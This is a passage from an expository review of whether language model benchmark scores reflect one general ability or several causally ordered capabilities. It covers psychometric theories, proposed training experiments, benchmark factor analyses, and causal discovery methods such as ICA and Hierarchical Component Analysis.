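The mechanisms can produce different results under intervention. The table below shows how much the other two test scores rise when training raises one score by one unit.

| Mechanism | Training on test 1 | Training on test 2 | Training on test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause, if training changes only the specific part | 0 on both | 0 on both | 0 on both |
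| Sampling, if training strengthens all of the test's elements | 0.5 on both | 0.5 on both | 0.5 on both |
| Mutualism | 0.25 on both | 0.25 on both | 0.25 on both |
| Causal order | 0.5 on both | 0 on test 1, 0.33 on test 3 | 0 on both |

Training on test 3 would distinguish sampling from a causal order, because only sampling predicts any transfer to the other tests. Training on test 1 alone would not, because the other tests gain 0.5 under both explanations.

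The common-cause explanation is harder to exclude because training might act on the factor itself. If training on test 1 raises the shared factor by 0.71 and the specific part of test 1 by 0.5, then test 1 gains 1 and the others gain 0.5, as under sampling. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test still applies. If training on test 1 improved scores on test 2 but not test 3, that would count against a common cause, unless the training had also taught something specific to test 2.

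### Process overlap theory

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) offer a modern version of sampling in which some elements matter far more than others. They argue that almost every mental test requires both executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a misleading answer, and skills from its own domain, such as vocabulary or mental rotation. In their account, tests from different domains correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of executive processes.

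One of their examples asks for the next number after 2, 4 and 8, with the choices 9, 12, 14 and 20. The obvious answer, 16, isn't a choice, so a person has to suppress it and find another rule, such as that the difference grows by two each time, which gives 14. People who know the arithmetic can therefore still fail what looks like an arithmetic question.

The theory treats executive processes as a bottleneck. Abilities add within a domain, where a strong skill can make up for a weak one, but the chances of success multiply across domains. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of handling the verbal part of a question and another has a 60% chance. If both have a 95% chance of handling the executive part, their chances of a correct answer are 86% and 57%. If both have only a 50% chance on the executive part, their chances fall to 45% and 30%. Weaker executive processes thus shrink the gap from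 29 to 15 percentage points, hiding much of the difference in verbal skill.

This predicts that tests will correlate more strongly in groups with weak executive processes, and that training a specific skill will help most where executive processes are already strong. For language models, losing track of instructions might be a similar bottleneck, because it could spoil both a proof and a summary. Wang's finding that effective dimensionality rises among the best models on some leaderboards fits the first prediction, but a narrower range of overall performance would produce the same rise.

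In this theory, *g* results from the overlap and does not cause performance, much as an index of general health summarizes a person's condition without causing it. But Kovacs and Conway accept the specific abilities below *g* as real causes.

They also claim that their theory avoids the standard objections to Thomson's. Some narrow tests have high *g* loadings, which shouldn't happen if a test's loading depended only on how many elements it used. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares others, but if elements were spread at random through the brain, it should impair every ability a little. They argue that loadings depend on a test's executive demands, and that the effects of damage depend on where it occurs.

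Mutualism could explain the evidence from brain damage differently. If abilities strengthen each other only while they develop, damage to one in adulthood need not affect the others. Kovacs and Conway find it implausible that distant abilities strengthen each other, as mutualism requires, but they think mutualism may explain how related skills form clusters.

Kan, van der Maas and Kievit (2016) argue in *Process Overlap Theory: Strengths, Limitations, and Challenges* that process overlap theory hardly differs from *g* theory if the executive processes simply add up. They compare the two theories to a pound of marbles and a single marble that weighs a pound. Multiplication makes process overlap theory distinctive, but they see no clear reason to reserve it for executive processes. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Spain can't make up for it by concentrating, so knowledge can be a bottleneck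 too. They also point out that vocabulary and knowledge tests have high *g* loadings despite being simple, and that the theory leaves out development.

Kan and colleagues also complained that the 2016 paper contained no simulations to support its view of *g*. In a conference abstract, Kovacs and Conway report simulations that include no single general ability but produce results that fit a factor model with *g* at the top. The simulations confirm that the theory can produce a general factor, but they are also another case of different mechanisms fitting the same model.

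### What each mechanism predicts

The table below extends the comparison to evidence researchers can collect on language models. Residual correlations are those that remain after removing the general factor.

| Observation | Common cause | Sampling | Process overlap | Mutualism | Causal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlations | None | None if the overlap is random; otherwise clusters | Clusters within each domain | None if couplings are equal; otherwise clusters | Usually some, between directly linked capabilities |
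| Best predictor of a held-out benchmark | The general score | Benchmarks that share the most elements with it | The general score and benchmarks from the same domain | The general score and closely coupled abilities | Mainly its direct causes and effects |
| Breadth of transfer | Every benchmark or none | Benchmarks that use the trained elements | Every domain for executive training; one domain for other training | All coupled abilities, often weakly | Later capabilities only |
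| Direction of transfer | No fixed direction | Equal in both directions | Mostly from executive processes to other tasks | Both directions, perhaps unequally | One direction |
| Stability across model families | Similar loadings | Similar if families solve the tasks in the same way | A stronger general factor in weaker families | Varies with how developers train the models | Same arrows and weights, even if correlations differ |

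Residual correlations are the weakest evidence in the table. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that process overlap theory predicts clusters of similar tests, because similar tests share domain-specific processes as well as general ones. But clusters can also come from uneven mutualism, or from a general factor with narrower factors beside it. Finding no residual correlations would be more informative, because it would count against most of the uneven versions.

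The direction of transfer is the most useful evidence on whether the factors form a causal hierarchy. A single asymmetry would not establish one, because uneven couplings could also make transfer stronger in one direction. Clear transfer forwards with none backwards would be much harder to explain without a causal order. "Equal in both directions" assumes that gains are measured in standard deviations and that training strengthens all of a test's elements equally.

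### A randomised training experiment

Van der Maas and colleagues write that biologists usually find the causal links in a complex system by disturbing its parts one at a time, and call for similar experiments on mental abilities. Language models are well suited to such experiments because researchers can make identical copies of a model, give each copy different training and test them all on the same day.

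Researchers would randomly assign copies of one base model to training on one of three capabilities, such as instruction-following, reading and mathematics, or to a control group. The control group would train on the same amount of unrelated text, to show how much any additional training changes scores, including losses when new training overwrites old skills. Random assignment removes model size, release date and ancestry as confounders.

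Suppose training raises the targeted capability by 6 points more than control training does, and scores on all three benchmarks have the same spread across models. The other two capabilities would then each gain 3 points under sampling, 1.5 under mutualism and zero under a common cause that the training doesn't affect. Under the causal order in the example, training the earliest capability would add 3 points to each of the others, training the middle one would add 2 points to the last, and training the last would add nothing to the others.

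Researchers would need many copies to detect such differences. If the scores of identically trained copies have a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 32 copies in each group, the difference from the control group has a standard error of 2 × √(2/32) = 0.5 points. A gain of 1.5 points would then be three standard errors from zero. The four groups would need 128 copies in total.

Even with random assignment, the training may change more than one capability, so researchers should build several data sets for each capability and remove material that obviously belongs to another. If two data sets raise instruction-following by the same amount but only one raises mathematics, the mathematics gain probably comes from something else in that data set. If mathematics rises along with instruction-following across very different data sets, it becomes more plausible that better instruction-following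 improves mathematics.

Training on different data sets also helps to distinguish sampling from a common cause. If training works through one general ability, the untargeted benchmarks should gain in the same proportions whichever data set is used, but if it strengthens separate elements, those proportions should change with the data. This comparison needs more than three benchmarks, with at least two per capability in different formats, so that practice with a question style isn't mistaken for transfer.

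Mutualism works through growth, so researchers could test every copy straight after the targeted training and again after all copies have had the same broad training. Under mutualism, the lead over the control group in untargeted abilities should grow during the second stage. If it didn't, that would not rule out mutualism, because shared training can also erase the original advantage, as it did in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Starting from an early checkpoint would leave more room for growth.

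A follow-up could measure how much of any transfer passes through the middle capability. In the causal order above, raising the first capability by one unit adds 0.5 to the third, but only 0.33 if researchers hold the middle one at its original level. They might do this by choosing, for each copy, a mixture of training data that leaves its score on the middle capability unchanged. They would also need to repeat the experiment on base models from different families, because an order found in one family might not hold in another.

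Even a clear result would not fully explain the correlations on a leaderboard. If raising instruction-following by one standard deviation raises mathematics by 0.1 standard deviations, that effect alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. The typical correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, so most of it would have to come from something else, such as scale or shared training data.

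## Do specific skills predict anything that a general score misses?

A model's average score on a set of benchmarks largely predicts its score on another benchmark, and adding narrower skills improves the prediction only slightly. Specific skills matter more when we compare closely matched models or predict which tasks a model will fail. In one recent test, two leading models with about the same general score differed by 17 percentage points on real work tasks.

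### Predicting scores on economic benchmarks

In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu tested whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that academic benchmarks don't. The scores come from a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The four economic benchmarks are GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (tasks that involve software tools and a simulated user). The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

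Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. According to the computer's file records, Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard. Zhu deposited the plan publicly only afterwards, and acknowledges that file records are weaker evidence than a registry's timestamp.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the shared variance | 74.5% | Yes |
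| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps one factor in all | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than an average does | The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | A gain of 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) | Yes |

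The effect of release date missed its threshold by 0.1 points, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in the factor's share runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89, the share fell by 24.1 points.

Zhu also extracted three factors, although parallel analysis supported only one. All four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of hard command-line coding loaded 0.82 on it, and a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers loaded 0.69, so the factor isn't specifically economic.

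Zhu left out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The plain average of those 11 explained 77.1% of the variance, while three factors explained 80.8%. The factors therefore explained about a sixth of the variance that the average missed. Of the four economic benchmarks, only τ²-Bench had a gain that could easily be due to chance. The factors improved predictions slightly more, on average, for the eight other benchmarks than for the economic ones, so what the plain average misses is not specific to paid work.

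These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights to avoid fitting noise. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which make predictions by repeatedly splitting the models into groups at score thresholds. With both methods, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks less accurately than the average did. Ridge regression is more credible here because it had the smallest errors, and 96 configurations are few for methods that must learn every threshold from the data. Still, the gain is weaker evidence than it would be if it appeared with all three methods.

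The gain may come from better weighting rather than from separate skills, because a plain average is not the best single score even when there is only one factor. Suppose one benchmark loads 0.95 on that factor and another loads 0.6. Their average correlates with the factor at 0.87, but a sum that gives the first benchmark ten times as much weight correlates at 0.95. The average would explain 62% of the variance in a third benchmark that loads 0.9, and the weighted sum would explain 74%.

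With three factors, the regression can adjust such weights to some extent, so a fairer comparison would use the best weighted single score. Zhu tested the first factor alone, and it explained only 11% of the variance in economic scores. But Zhu notes that these data only weakly determine the factor's direction, so it was probably a poor substitute for the best single score.

### Why a useful factor can fail the retention test

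The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, but several factors predicted them better than an average did. Both results can hold because a dimension can be too small for parallel analysis to keep and still large enough to improve predictions.

The earlier example of three mathematics and three reading benchmarks shows how a discarded component can improve prediction. The benchmarks correlated at 0.8 within each subject and 0.6 between subjects, and the Kaiser rule discarded the second component, mathematics relative to reading. We can use those six benchmarks to predict a fourth mathematics benchmark that follows the same pattern. Their average has a variance of 0.73 and a covariance of 0.7 with the new benchmark, so it explains 0.7² / 0.73 = 67% of the new benchmark's variance. The difference between the mathematics and reading averages, which is the discarded component,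 has a variance of 0.53 and a covariance of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it explains another 0.2² / 0.53 = 7.5% and raises the total to about 74%.

The number of models also affects the two tests differently. With 96 rows and 12 unrelated benchmarks, chance can produce a second eigenvalue of up to 1.57, which is above Zhu's 0.91. The prediction test compares two forecasts for the same models, so their shared errors cancel out and a small difference can be statistically clear.

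### Claude's distinctive profile

The second component in Epoch AI's data is another small dimension of this kind, and it separates Claude models from OpenAI's. Its largest weight, 0.42, is on a test of simulated office work. A model with a high value on it is better at agent tasks than its general level would suggest, but not necessarily better overall.

The component is only borderline significant, and it may partly reflect how Epoch AI filled gaps in the score matrix. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, several of these may be other Claude models, which would make Claude models look more alike than they are. The five highest-scoring models are also successive versions from one company, two of them versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence.

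However, Zhu's three factors show a similar contrast in newer models and a mostly different set of tests. Agent tasks loaded mainly on one factor, while a benchmark of unsolved-style physics problems loaded 0.99 on another and 0.02 on the agent factor. Those factors also failed the retention test, but it would be a coincidence if noise had produced the same contrast twice.

Epoch AI treats the component as slight evidence for a "contingent" world, where developers must train each ability separately, rather than a "deep" world, where one ability governs everything. It suggests testing a model on an unusual task that its developers did not train it for, to see whether the score matches its general level. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

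### Models with the same general score

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The order reverses on the software engineering version of the index, where Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. On the mathematics version, Astra set a record of 170. The gaps between Astra and Fable 5.1 are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but large enough to change which model a programmer should choose.

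OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard for human employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which nearly tie on the index, both met 65% of the requirements on average. Differences between models can be larger on realistic work, but these two models' average scores were the same.

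It did not hold for the next pair of models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on the index. The October round had only 11 tasks, so if the November round had about as many, a few tasks could account for much of the gap. The percentages also don't measure how much of the work a model can take over. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, and Hong and colleagues say they would reject or revise work at the 65% level.

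Models with similar general scores can also differ in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon close behind Opus 5.5 on the Epoch index.

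A benchmark that counts only correct answers can't measure this difference. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses 59% of the time and gives about 24 wrong answers, while the other guesses 4% of the time and gives about two. Both score 60, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give them scores of about 36 and 58.

To guess less, a model may need the skill of recognising what it doesn't know. Guessing less may also be a tendency that developers encourage or discourage in training. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring such tendencies, or propensities, as well as capabilities. If guessing is mainly a tendency, it belongs in a model's profile but is not evidence of another ability.

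### Adding people to the index

A single index works less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, the test of very hard science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

In August 2026, researchers therefore fitted a version of Epoch's index with four abilities. They treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as the weighted sum of abilities increases. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend most purely on them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long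 tasks) and legacy QA (older question-answering tests). Leading models ranked above every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and probably between average adults and experts on fluid intelligence.

The four axes depend partly on assumptions, because only 6% of the score matrix was filled in. Without them, repeated runs produced different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The legacy axis may also reflect timing more than skill, since nobody had run its most typical benchmarks on models released after mid-2024.

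The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index. But that comparison included people and the puzzles they find easy, so it doesn't show how much four axes would help among models alone.

### Rating the demands of each question

An average also doesn't show which questions a model answers correctly. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They recommend comparing how each model's success rate changes with task difficulty.

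Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, do this for many kinds of difficulty. Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It rates what each question demands before looking at any model's scores. Written rubrics define 18 demands on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven are capabilities such as logical reasoning, five are kinds of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long a person would need to answer it. For example, in one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

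GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers keep only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability score is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push that percentage below 40%, but the score would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

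The ADeLe Team then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard each question is to guess. They scored the predictors on the same measure Hardy and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The predictors averaged 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 on tasks they had not seen. Predictors that work from the text of the question did about as well on familiar tasks but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

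These results don't show that 18 abilities are necessary. A model's general score gives the same prediction for every question, so any information about the questions would improve on it. A more informative comparison would be with a single rating of each question's overall difficulty. Zhou and colleagues say that much of the predictability comes from how unusual, long and guessable a question is, none of which is a specific skill. The ADeLe Team reports that length alone is very predictive, but that adding the other demands improves predictions substantially.

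Differences between the models' profiles are better evidence for specific skills. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds were stronger in models trained to reason step by step. If one general ability determined all 18 specific ones, larger size and reasoning training should raise them in the same proportions.

Zhou and colleagues also use the profiles to explain failures. If a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 fails a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the explanation is that its second ability is too low. They call this a causal explanation, but they compare different questions and models without changing any one ability. Training that raised only the second ability would test the explanation.

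### Does this make factor analysis obsolete?

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades building varied tests. Neither condition holds for language models. If every current model can read English well, reading ability hardly varies between them, so it won't appear as a factor, even though almost every question requires it. An ability that nearly all models lack won't appear either, but it could become a factor once some of them acquire it.

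The team also objects that Epoch's index depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Lee reports a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart report 166, probably because Epoch re-estimated the index with new scores. ADeLe avoids this problem by estimating each model's abilities from its own answers alone.

Benchmarks also often don't measure what their designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the demands that 14 benchmarks are supposed to test with the demands their questions actually make. The best match was only 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%. A mathematics benchmark that also requires careful reading will correlate with reading benchmarks even if mathematical and reading ability are unrelated. The overlapping demands produce this correlation in the same way that the dice do in Thomson's explanation.

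Defenders of factor analysis can reply that it is meant to describe differences between models, and that someone choosing between two models that both read English well doesn't need a reading factor. But someone predicting whether a model will fail at a new kind of task needs to know which ability limits it, and such an analysis can miss that ability if all current models lack it.

A factor model with only one to three underlying capabilities can still produce uneven profiles, though the ADeLe Team also thinks this is inconsistent. If a single factor makes all benchmarks correlate at 0.73, it leaves 27% of each benchmark's variance unexplained. A model's score on a benchmark will then typically differ from what its general level predicts by about half a standard deviation (√0.27 = 0.52).

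Choosing the dimensions in advance doesn't show that they are separate abilities inside a model either. The demands for abstraction and for some other kinds of thinking correlate at more than 0.8 across questions. Even if every demand were distinct, the 18 abilities could rise and fall together across models, and a factor analysis of the profiles could find a general factor. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of dimensions matters little, as long as researchers test which ones predict performance. That supports using the scales for prediction, but it also means that predictive success can't show which abilities a causal graph should contain.

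## How can a causal order be inferred from scores alone?

Every causal order can fit the correlations between capabilities equally well, so inferring an order from a leaderboard requires further information. Jin and colleagues use the shape of the score distributions and differences between base models in how strongly one capability affects another. If their assumptions hold, unlimited data would determine the order of the capabilities but not the size of the effects. Leaderboard data probably violate some of those assumptions.

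### The problem with normally distributed scores

Suppose reading and mathematics scores both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. If reading affects mathematics, then mathematics = 0.5 × reading + noise. If mathematics affects reading, then reading = 0.5 × mathematics + noise. The noise has a variance of 0.75 in both equations.

We could try to choose between the equations by checking whether the noise is independent of the supposed cause, meaning that knowing the cause gives us no information about the noise. Regression in either direction leaves noise that is uncorrelated with the predictor. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, but not if they jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). In that case, both equations pass the check, however many models we test. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) works through a case like this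 and notes that both equations pass only if the cause and the noise are both normal.

### How other distributions break the tie

In the invented example below, scores are points above or below the average. A model's reading score is +10 or −10 with equal probability. Its mathematics score is its reading score plus a separate influence, which is also +10 or −10 with equal probability. This gives four equally common kinds of model.

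| Reading | Mathematics | Noise if reading is the cause | Noise if mathematics is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| +10 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| −10 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| −10 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

Regressing mathematics on reading gives a slope of 1. The noise is +10 or −10 equally often, whether reading is high or low, so it is independent of reading. Regressing reading on mathematics gives a slope of 0.5. The noise in this regression is always 0 when mathematics is +20 or −20, and always +10 or −10 when mathematics is average, so it depends on mathematics even though the two are uncorrelated. Only the equation with reading as the cause passes the check.

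*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) explains why this works in general. Mathematics is the sum of two independent influences, and if the causal direction is reversed, the noise term is a different weighted sum of the same two. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such sums can be independent only if the influences they share are normally distributed.

Other assumptions could also determine the causal order. For example, if every variable had the same noise variance, the earliest variable would have the smallest total variance. That would be a poor assumption for benchmarks, because rescaling a score changes its variance without changing any causal relationship.

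### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) applies the same idea to many variables at once. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) describes the goal as finding weighted sums of the observed variables that are as independent and as far from normal as possible. Factor analysis usually requires only that factors be uncorrelated, which leaves the analyst free to rotate them. Independence is stricter and removes that freedom if at most one of the influences is normally distributed, as *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (2012) assumes.

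In the example, ICA would find two components. The first is the reading score, with weights (1, 0) on reading and mathematics, and the second is the mathematics score minus the reading score, with weights (−1, 1). ICA can't determine which component belongs to which variable. It also can't determine how large each component is, because doubling a component and halving its effect leaves the scores unchanged.

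Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2012), in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, work out the causal order from the zeros. The component (1, 0) gives mathematics no weight, so it must be reading's own influence. That leaves (−1, 1) for mathematics, so mathematics equals reading plus an influence of its own. Their method is called LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model ("Gaussian" is another word for normal).

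### Why unobserved capabilities require several groups

LiNGAM assumes that we observe the variables in the causal graph. A leaderboard gives us only benchmark scores, and each benchmark may draw on several capabilities. In the example, the same scores could arise because reading ability improves mathematical ability, or simply because the mathematics questions require careful reading.

Causal representation learning aims to recover unobserved variables and the causal graph between them. Legaspi, Dong and colleagues (2025) also applied it to people in *Learning Hidden Causal Factors from Psychometrics Data Using Distributional Information*, looking for hidden causes in surveys of personality, teacher burnout and multitasking. They say their results await confirmation.

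Much of the theory requires interventions that each change one hidden variable, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what the variables are. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) instead uses several groups of data. The causal weights differ between groups, but the link from hidden variables to observations stays the same.

Suppose reading ability affects mathematical ability with a weight of 0.5 in one group of models and 1 in another. The reading benchmark measures reading ability alone, while the mathematics score is the sum of the two abilities. Reading therefore raises the mathematics score by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 per point in one group and 1 + 1 = 2 in the other. ICA would find these components:

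| Group | Reading's own influence | Mathematics' own influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reading score | mathematics score − 1.5 × reading score |
| 2 | reading score | mathematics score − 2 × reading score |

Reading ability has no causes in the graph, so its formula is the same in both groups. The formula for the influence on mathematics changes because it subtracts an effect of reading that differs between the groups. If mathematical ability affected reading ability instead, the formula for mathematics would stay the same. But if the causal weights were the same in both groups, neither formula would change, and either order would fit the scores.

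### The model of language model capabilities

Jin and colleagues treat the fine-tuned variants of each base model as one group. Two equations describe the variants of base model *k*:

z = Wₖz + s

x = Gz

Here x contains a variant's six benchmark scores and z contains its three capabilities. Wₖ contains the causal weights between capabilities, and s contains the sources, one outside influence for each capability. G contains the weights that link capabilities to benchmarks, much like the loadings in a factor model. Wₖ differs between base models, but G is the same for all of them.

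The causal interpretation depends on each source acting directly on only one capability and affecting the others only through it. Fine-tuning counts as an intervention here, so training on instructions would ideally change only the source for instruction-following. Any gain in mathematics would then have to come from the effect of instruction-following on mathematics.

The researchers chose three capabilities because three principal components explain more than 95% of the variance in leaderboard scores. They compared only base models whose variants differ along nearly the same three dimensions, which a shared G requires.

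Unlike the factor model, the equation x = Gz has no residual term e, so with six benchmarks and three capabilities it can't exactly reproduce measurement error or skills that affect only one benchmark.

### Hierarchical Component Analysis

Jin and colleagues estimate this model with an algorithm called Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA). In the invented example below, capability A affects B, and both affect C. Three benchmarks each measure one capability, so we can check the algorithm's answer. The table gives each source's weight on each benchmark.

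| Base model | Source of A | Source of B | Source of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 1, 0) | (−0.2, −0.4, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.3, −0.1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.2, 1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.5, 1) |

For base model 1, the source of B is B − 0.5A. In other words, B equals 0.5A plus its own source.

HCA separates the sources by running ICA on each group. This recovers the rows of weights in the table, but not their labels A, B and C.

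ICA may list the three rows in a different order for each group. Three rows have six possible orders, so HCA tries all 6³ = 216 combinations for three groups, or 6⁴ = 1,296 for four.

For each combination, HCA projects out the part of each row that earlier rows explain, then checks whether the residuals in the same position agree across base models. In the correct order, the rows for A already agree. Removing the part of B's row that lies along A's row leaves (0, 1, 0) for every base model. Removing the part of C's row that lies in the plane spanned by A's and B's rows leaves (0, 0, 1).

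If HCA puts C before B, removing A's row from C's leaves the residuals (0, −0.4, 1), (0, −0.1, 1) and (0, −0.5, 1). These point in different directions, so this order fails. The requirement that the residuals all point along one line is called the rank-one condition, because a table of such rows has rank one. Real data never satisfy it exactly, so HCA takes the single direction that best fits the residuals from all groups. The direction for each position in the order gives the formula for one capability in terms of the benchmark scores.

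HCA then estimates a triangular table of causal weights separately for each base model, with zeros wherever a later capability would affect an earlier one. It chooses the weights that, combined with the shared formulas, come closest to the rows ICA found.

**Choose the order with the smallest inexactness coefficient.** The coefficient measures how far the fitted model departs from one with independent sources. HCA recalculates each source from the fitted model and expresses it as a weighted sum of the components that ICA found. In an exact model, each source would match one component. HCA scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which makes each square a share of the source's variance. The formula for *d* capabilities is

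inexactness coefficient = (1/d) × the sum of all the squared weights on the wrong components

If the wrong components account for 0%, 4% and 9% of the variance of three sources, the coefficient is 0.13/3, or about 0.043. HCA calculates this coefficient for every group and takes the largest value, called the maximum inexactness coefficient. The best order is the one with the smallest maximum.

### What a small coefficient shows

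With only one group, every order has a coefficient of zero, because any three-by-three table of weights can be written as a triangular table multiplied by another table. Each additional group adds three conditions, one for each entry that has to be zero. Four groups give nine conditions, which makes an exact fit very unlikely without a common order, even after 1,296 attempts. When the fit is only approximate, it is harder to say how small the coefficient must be to suggest a common order. The search also covers different sets of base models, which gives it more chances of finding a low coefficient. We could judge how small it must be by running the same search on simulated groups with no common order.

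A low coefficient is also weak evidence if the rows hardly differ between groups. Suppose abilities strengthen each other, as in mutualism, with the same couplings for every base model. ICA would produce the same rows in each group, apart from their scale, and every causal order would have a coefficient of zero. Skills with no effect on each other would give the same result. So the coefficient can be evidence about order only if the causal weights differ between base models by more than estimation error.

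The coefficient is based on the assumption that ICA found independent components. Shimizu and colleagues recommend testing for independence separately with nonlinear correlations, because many ICA algorithms force the ordinary correlations to zero. They add that no such check can fully confirm a causal model without experiments.

Another limitation is that there are six benchmarks but only three components. Jin and colleagues point out that the coefficient ignores any part of the fitted formulas outside the three dimensions ICA used for that group. Two quite different formulas could therefore have the same coefficient. The researchers also report how well a single direction fits the residuals and how far the fitted rows are from those ICA found.

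### The identifiability theorem

Jin and colleagues prove that HCA would find the correct order with unlimited data, if ICA recovers the sources exactly and the model is exactly true. The proof covers graphs in which each capability affects all later ones. It also requires the following:

- There are at least as many groups as capabilities.
- The sources within each group are independent, and none of them is normal. Each has a different distribution.
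- The causal weights differ enough between groups.

The number of groups matters because a capability with two causes has a row of three weights in each group. The theorem requires these rows to span three dimensions, which takes at least three groups, and even three may not be enough. If the effects of A and B on C were 0.2 and 0.4 in one group, 0.3 and 0.5 in another, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the last, the rows would span only two dimensions, because the effect of B would be 0.2 larger than the effect of A in every group.

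Under these conditions, only a correct causal order gives a coefficient of zero. The theorem doesn't establish how many models a researcher needs. Jin and Syrgkanis tested an earlier algorithm, LiNGCReL, in simulations with 5, 8 or 10 hidden variables, and it recovered the whole graph exactly in about 80% of cases. Although the simulated data came from an exact linear causal model, the results were quite sensitive to a threshold the user must set. HCA tolerates imperfect data better by design, but a leaderboard is a harder test than these simulations.

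### What the scores leave undetermined

Even under ideal conditions, HCA may mix each capability with those earlier in the causal order. The formula for A is correct apart from its scale, but the formula for B may include any amount of A, and the formula for C may include any amount of A and B.

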